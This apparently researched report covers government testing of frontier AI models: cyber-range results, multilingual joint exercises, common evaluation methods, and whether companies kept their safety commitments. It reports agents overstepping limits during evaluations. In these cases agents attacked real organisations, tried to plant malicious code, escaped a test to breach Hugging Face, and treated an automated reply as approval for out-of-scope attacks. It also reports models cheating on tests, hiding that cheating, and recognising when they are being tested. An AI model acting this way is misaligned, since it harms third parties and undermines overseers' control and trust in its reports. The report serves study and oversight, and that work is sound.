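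A single success shows that a model can complete an attack of this kind, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it will. By the usual statistical methods, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Two equally capable models would produce a gap this large roughly a third of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos had improved, because the earlier version had failed it.

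Mythos had failed earlier because it got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The results could understate what Mythos can do. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. In other ways the test was too easy, because the range had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

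#### The harder range

UK AISI designed Zero Energy partly to answer that question. It had stronger security than The Last Ones, and the institute hadn't deliberately built a route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the testers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every attempt, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

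Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten, but they came from a slightly different test than UK AISI had planned. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no passwords. The next version will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

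Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences between the test network and a real company's. The test network had no cloud services, no real users and no security updates from September 2026 or later, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The caveats are therefore less reassuring for a business with weak security.

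#### Tests of open-weight models

UK AISI also tests open-weight models. In 2026 it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, defenders will have less than a year between the first test of a dangerous ability and its appearance in an open-weight model.

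That July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. UK AISI published the result a month after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its own results.

### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that models under evaluation had acted against real systems. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a set-up error left an outside testing environment connected to the internet (both cases summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Logan Graham, who leads the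 Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the Hugging Face breach as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when a security alert showed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

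In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

#### Who was to blame

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber filters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised at the lack of network restrictions and thought attacks on real targets were an "entirely unsurprising" result. The institute accepts part of this criticism. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

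Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible without breaking its rules. Those instructions don't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told them to deceive people, or explicitly told them not to. The set-up made the incident possible, but a person given the same task would probably have understood that it didn't involve strangers on the internet.

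UK AISI has since added tighter network controls and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On the day UK AISI disclosed the incident, a second outside tester reported more cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

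#### The halt to external testing

Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. UK AISI continued its runs with Mythos 5 until 28 July, so the halt either didn't cover the institute or didn't take effect there immediately. Anthropic had good reason to stop while it worked out what had gone wrong, but such a halt leaves outsiders less able to check a model when they have most reason to worry about it.

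### Testing whether a model stays within its limits

Cyber range tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. The July incidents raised the separate question of whether a model will attack something it has no permission to access. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before its release, this time entirely in simulation.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The Astra and Sol percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, for example. If those were the counts, the difference is unlikely to be chance. When the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

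Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test therefore can't show how Astra would behave if a human supervisor refused.

The percentages also don't measure how often Astra will misbehave in ordinary use, because UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks and had built the test around a known kind of failure. In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra instead did better than Sol, with 34 serious warnings against 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The results could both be right if Astra behaves better than Sol on most tasks but worse in the situation UK AISI tested.

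OpenAI had the British result before it released Astra on 3 September. The risk it identified didn't prevent the launch, but OpenAI made the result public in the model's safety report. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September.

### Why a result can mislead

#### Time and changes to the model

The testers had limited time, so the 2024 joint reports predicted that users would find ways to improve the models' performance and, in Claude's case, to get past its safeguards more thoroughly.

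The company may also change the model after handing it over. New filters can make the public version safer than the tested one, and further training can make it more capable. Mythos Preview kept the same name between April and May 2026, yet the later version completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete. A statement that "the government tested this model" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the version.

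#### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results. It was also unsure when the agents in the July incident understood that they were acting on the real internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the same problem and adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

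Hiding the signs of a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

#### Cheating

A model can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal through a prohibited or out-of-scope action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's July study tried to do this. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

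The AI Security Institute found that the models didn't consistently report cheating when asked afterwards, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did, which takes much longer than checking a flag.

#### No standard method for agents

Testers don't yet have an agreed way to run an agent, so they have to choose its tools and prompts, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can use. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field seemed to be improving.

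Even figures from the same institute can be hard to compare. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. When it later compared Mythos with GPT-5.5, Mythos scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Setting Mythos's April score against GPT-5.5's later one would wrongly put Mythos ahead. Different tasks or budgets may explain the change in Mythos's score.

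## Common test methods across countries

Comparing results from testers in different countries is harder than comparing UK AISI's own two scores for Mythos Preview. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 led its rivals on CAISI's hacking challenges but not on UK AISI's. At Bletchley, governments had said they would plan to work towards shared methods in due course. Their testing bodies have since run three joint exercises and published a guide, but still have no fixed protocol that would make results interchangeable between countries.

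### What two testers have to agree on

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed joint guidance on the problem. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU. The guide says testers should always judge answers with the same criteria and graders. It gives them more freedom in how they get the answers, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

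If two institutes want to compare their results for the same model, they need to match or at least disclose:

- the tasks
- the language, including who translated the tasks and how
- the prompts and settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering
- the tools, if the model works as an agent
- the version of the model, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards are on
- the number of attempts at each task
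- the rule for turning those attempts into a score
- the graders, who may be people, a simple program or another AI model

Testers can easily overlook which company hosts a model. Two cloud companies can offer the same open-weight model, but one may run a compressed copy that is cheaper and less capable.

#### An invented example

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and two governments agree that a model is dangerous if it solves at least 50 of them. The model has a 20% chance of solving any task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a task at least once in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.8^*k*. These invented numbers give the following average results:

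| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Below the threshold |
| 3 | 49 | Below the threshold |
| 5 | 67 | Dangerous |
| 10 | 89 | Dangerous |

An institute that allows one attempt would clear the model, while one that allows ten would call it dangerous. The scoring rule alone can cause the same disagreement. Suppose both institutes allow ten attempts, but one reports the average success rate and the other reports how often at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. From the same records, the first will report about 20% and the second 89%.

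A model may solve some real tasks almost every time and others never, so extra attempts usually help less than they do here. On the American challenges, o1 scored 35% on average and 45% within ten attempts. Even with this smaller gap, whether it reached a 40% threshold would have depended on which score was used.

Both scoring rules are reasonable. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is suited to measuring what a persistent attacker could do, while the average success rate across attempts is more useful to a business that needs the model to work the first time.

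### The International Network

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 and started work in San Francisco on 21 November that year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya wasn't a party to the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy were, but didn't join the Network as separate members.

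The members gave the Network its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They also made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year. The 2024 mission statement emphasised understanding risks and minimising harm, whereas the 2026 guide presents good measurement as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption". These changes probably affected the Network's public image more than its technical work, which had been about test methods from the start.

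In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that the Network's members would meet at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. It's hard to identify anything the summit added to the Network's methods. The institute's next account, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), traces the members' later papers to questions in the February article and doesn't mention a result from India.

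That account describes a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside a machine learning conference. The Network still had its ten original members, including the United States, and had just completed its guide.

### The three joint exercises

#### A pilot on one model

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first exercise, which the Network published in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in all three exercises. It reports that the United States ran one of the first exercise's benchmarks in 14 languages, and that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

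The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called the pilot a proof of concept, meant to explore questions of method rather than produce new safety findings. The pilot's main practical lesson was that testers should agree on prompts and software before they start. They did this for the cyber tests in the second exercise and found that it saved time when interpreting the results.

#### Ten languages

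In the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The members presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

The testers began with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though some translations covered only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments.

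Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The gap was much wider for some jailbreaks. In Japan's own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

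The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). The most common reason was that a model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

In the Japanese tests, human reviewers found 111 of the two models' 800 answers to one set of prompts unacceptable, and the judge missed 59 of them. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. An institute that relied on this judge in Japanese would have thought both models safer than they were. In Kiswahili, however, Kenya's reviewers found that the judge also marked some safe answers as unsafe.

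Human graders were also an imperfect reference. French and English reviewers saw similar answers to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly with one another, and a single reviewer could change their mind on a second reading. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them to agree with it. If so, their real disagreement with the judge was larger than the figures show.

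Translation caused some of the problems. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid as tests of misuse.

Even so, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages occurred because the model gave a different answer, not because reviewers judged similar answers differently. A faulty translation can also change the answer, so not all of these cases reveal a weakness in the model's safeguards.

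Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether a slightly different computing set-up affected the results. The main figures come from one run per language, which the testers accepted after several trial runs gave similar totals. They recommended multiple runs in future.

Britain led a separate cyber test of Mistral Large. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a common set-up with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. The model made 800 attempts at the 40 Cybench challenges, in English and Korean, and 130,000 attempts at a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Members studied the records with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. They warned readers not to treat the results of either part as a judgement on whether a model was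 fit for release.

#### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published it alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (17 July 2025). Nine members, not including the United States, took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks.

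Members' roles varied more this time. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France added tasks and tried a different prompt for the AI judge, while South Korea changed the size of the model and the randomness of its answers. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran cyber tests.

Grading was harder than in the language exercise. Adan and colleagues report that AI judges and human reviewers disagreed on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The two exercises used different tasks and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that an agent's work is harder to grade than a single answer. The AI Security Institute concluded that testers need to examine an agent's steps as well as its final result, because the agent may reason or act unsafely even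 when the outcome is harmless. Translation is also harder with agents because testers have to decide whether to translate only the task or also the names of the tools the agent uses.

#### Who ran the tests

The institutes that led the three exercises also ran the main tests. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any exercise. They note that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

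This division of labour limits what we can learn about comparability from the exercises. In the language tests, most members graded answers that Singapore had produced, so the exercise measured how well graders agreed much more than whether ten institutes working separately would have got the same result. The reruns by Australia and Japan came closer to testing this, as did the cyber tests that three members ran in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026.

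### What became common practice

After the San Diego meeting, members agreed on eight general points, which UK AISI and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, both published. NIST's version is titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, report uncertainty and consider different languages. Few testers would object to any of this, and they left harder questions open, such as how much to publish about a dangerous ability and how flexible a template for test reports should be.

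The guide of July 2026 is more specific, and some of its advice matches the lessons of the exercises:

- Evaluators should check an AI judge against human graders on a representative sample of answers.
- They should keep the tasks they use to improve their prompts separate from those they use for the final score. As a starting point, the guide suggests 70–80% of tasks for the first purpose and 20–30% for the second.
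- They should make several attempts at each task and report how they combined the results.
- They should keep complete logs and record the model's version, host and settings.

The guide doesn't prescribe a set of tasks, a number of attempts or a threshold, so both institutes in the invented example could follow all its advice and still reach opposite verdicts, although readers of their reports could see why.

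The guide also covers only part of what government testers do. NAAIMES limits it to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Yet UK AISI tests agents in its cyber ranges and tests safeguards in its work on jailbreaks. NAAIMES members plan to address agents next. The guide is also written for third-party evaluators, so members haven't adopted it as rules for their own tests of unreleased models.

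The United States was absent from the third exercise, but the guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft guide to automated evaluation. It also refers readers to a joint paper by CAISI and UK AISI on analysing test logs.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, cites the Network's Singapore-led testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), when discussing how safety training is less effective in languages other than English. The citation suggests industry interest in the Network's work, but it does not show that developers have adopted the testing method.

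### Whether a shared protocol exists

Countries can cooperate on testing to very different degrees. The table gives the position in late 2026 for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Form of cooperation | What it means | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Institutes run tests together and publish what they learn about methods | Yes, in three exercises |
| Agreed good practice | Institutes recommend the same procedures, which nobody has to follow | Partly, for automated tests but not yet for agents |
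| Formal standard | A recognised standards body adopts requirements that testers can be checked against | No known standard |
| Mutual recognition | One country accepts another's test instead of repeating it | No known agreement |

Formal standards exist for other aspects of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, but not how to test whether a model can break into a network. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it doesn't set a common test.

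Governments already have mutual recognition for some products. For example, a laboratory in one country can test telecommunications equipment against another country's rules. A similar arrangement for AI would save companies from repeating tests, and countries without early access to a model could rely on results from countries that have it. But a government would need to trust the testers, agree with their threshold and see enough of the evidence before accepting a foreign result.

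Secrecy makes common test methods harder to establish because most foreign institutes can't check whether their own tests measure the same thing as the classified American cyber benchmark. The US government's request that developers withhold new models from UK AISI was also a step away from mutual recognition while it lasted. Joint tests, like the one CAISI and UK AISI ran on Kimi K3, are more practical for now because the institutes can agree on the method in advance.

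Mutual recognition could also leave smaller members dependent on the few that run the tests. Kenya designed fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more and take longer, but it would provide better evidence on whether separate institutes get the same results.

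China is not a member of the Network. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the American announcement included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments could use that channel to warn each other about a dangerous failure without agreeing on how to test a model.

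## Whether companies have kept their testing promises

A shared test method would make results comparable, but outsiders would still need to know whether a company had let anyone run the test. For most models, they can't find out. The access agreements are secret, British ministers won't name the models UK AISI has tested, and CAISI stopped publishing its own assessments in June 2026. Anyone checking a company's promises has to rely mainly on what the company publishes, such as its safety framework and system cards (safety reports released with new models).

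This evidence can understate or overstate a company's testing. A company that tests a model thoroughly but publishes nothing, perhaps because the details would help attackers, looks the same as one that did no testing. Another company may call its testing "rigorous" when nobody outside can confirm it.

A lack of public evidence proves that a company broke its promise only if it promised to publish something. If a company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and has not published one, it broke its promise. But when a company promised to red-team its models and there is no public report of it, outsiders can't tell whether the red-teaming happened.

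### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 White House pledge. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores all 16 companies on each one. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

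Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, though two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording. The whole team settled the disputed answers.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The average on red-teaming was lower, at 35%. The table shows the questions most closely related to testing, and one about capabilities for comparison.

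| Question | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company red-team its models internally? | 7 |
| Does it use outside experts for red-teaming? | 8 |
| Does its red-teaming cover all the risks in the pledge? | 2 |
| Does it share non-public information with a government? | 2 |
| Does it publish safety evaluations? | 5 |
| Does it report what its models can do? | 16 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned points for both full risk coverage and sharing with a government. They earned the second point through their 2024 memoranda with CAISI, so it shows that they had agreed to give access but not how often they gave it.

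Google scored zero for sharing with a government, but UK AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had worked with Google DeepMind for two years, including on model testing. That work would have begun around the end of 2023, so the score probably reflects what Google had published more than what it had done.

Some of the other zeros may be unfair for a different reason. The study scored every company's flagship model, even if the company's pledge didn't cover it. Wang and colleagues point out that the eight companies that joined in September 2023 had a different threshold from the first seven. Their commitments covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model, so a company that never released a better one had nothing to test under the pledge.

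The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%, because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the table. The error doesn't affect the red-teaming scores, but it is a reason not to rely much on small differences between companies' scores.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated early list, covers 20 signatories, four of which joined after the original 16. It lists 11 companies with a published framework, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other seven had published nothing that METR counted.

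The list probably dates from soon after the deadline, in which case slightly more than half of the signatories met it. By December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks, the only new one being Nvidia's.

| Signatories | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) |
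| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, over seven months after the Seoul summit. Several companies probably published theirs in the last few weeks before the deadline. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, had one before they made the promise.

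The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded that most of the original 16 companies had failed to meet every part of the commitment. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy, names Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

#### xAI's late framework

xAI had only a draft in METR's early list, and METR counted it among the published policies by December 2025. Whether xAI missed the deadline depends on whether a draft counts. The Seoul text requires companies to publish a framework and doesn't mention drafts, but a draft leaves outsiders unsure which rules the company is actually following. The Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that fell short.

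xAI's later record is also weak. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and had still not published a safety report for it by the end of August, according to TIME. In 2026 it didn't answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which is the main thing a framework is supposed to provide.

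#### Still missing in 2026

As of 3 June 2026, the index's cutoff for evidence, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, about sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai completed the survey, but Mistral did not. Mistral responded to the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that the approach penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

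This is a reasonable position on open models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral signed a promise to publish a framework and then didn't. Meta has also released open-weight models, and it published a framework.

#### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep the promise to publish a framework by publishing a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

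The benchmark is demanding for such a young field. Even a framework that combined the best practice of every company would have scored only 54%. But the assessment also found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. This makes their promises hard to check, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can keep its word without pausing.

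### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. Google published the model card, its name for a system card, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

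Google first explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once the model was ready for its full launch. But TIME reports that Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users a few days before she said this.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatures. It asks the company to:

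- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government bodies and outside testers involved with each model, and when they tested it

Google DeepMind denied the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, adding that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company then confirmed that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

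#### What the Seoul text required

The accusation combines several complaints, and some are stronger than others when set against the text of the commitments:

| Complaint | What Google had promised | Was the promise broken? |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of safety tests at launch | To assess risks before deploying a model | Not if Google ran the tests it describes, which outsiders can't confirm |
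| UK AISI got the model after release | To consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | No, because the text doesn't require access for any government |
| The full report came a month late | To be open about how it carries out the commitments | Unclear, because the text sets no deadline |
| Google wouldn't say whether governments had tested the model | To explain "how, if at all" governments take part | Probably, until it answered in August |

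PauseAI makes a similar distinction in its background paper, accusing Google of breaking the "spirit" of the first commitment, on risk assessment, but of "explicitly" breaking the eighth, on explaining the role of outsiders. That seems about right, although Google could argue that the eighth commitment doesn't require a separate explanation for every model. UK AISI's late access would breach only what ministers said companies had agreed at Bletchley, and nobody has published that agreement.

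The British government was well placed to settle whether Google had complied, since UK AISI knew when it had received the model. In July 2025, an MP asked for the government's assessment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, but she didn't say whether Google had complied.

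OpenAI has also published a safety report late. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first model card. OpenAI said it had tested the product rigorously before launch. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

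### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic was the first company to promise publicly that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models in that situation, as quoted by PC Gamer.

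Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports, plus an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that Anthropic would previously have paused alone, but would now consider pausing depending on what its competitors do.

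Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Semafor, an executive said of the pause that it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

That argument has some merit. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business.

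It's harder to say whether Anthropic broke a promise to governments. The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach if it tells the public and gives reasons, and Anthropic did both. There is also no public evidence that the old policy would have required a pause at the time. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, even if the right to change approach technically permits it.

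Other companies have made similar changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some frameworks were getting weaker without a clear explanation.

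The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the overall grades, none of which was higher than a C+. The claim that the pledges changed depends less on the reviewers' judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

### Models shared, changed and withheld

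Companies have also kept some important promises. System cards and the institutes' reports show that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers several major models before release. Both companies have also held back models they considered too risky. The table lists the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 and the source of the evidence that seems to have led to each outcome.

| Model | Government access before release | What happened | Evidence behind it |
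|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not for UK AISI | Google released it | No known government finding |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | Government test, partly after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | UK AISI, probably before the announcement | Anthropic kept it from the public | Mainly Anthropic's own tests |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | CAISI, shortly before the restrictions | The US government took them off the market for a time | Officials' security concerns, with little influence from CAISI's results |
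| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | OpenAI released it and published the British finding | OpenAI's own assessment and safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn 2026) | None known | OpenAI ended work on it | OpenAI's own tests |

There is no clear public case of a government test stopping or delaying a launch. Government tests led to fixes, such as those to ChatGPT Agent, but the decisions to withhold a model came from the companies. There could be a case that was never made public. If UK AISI had privately persuaded a company to wait a month, neither would necessarily have announced it.

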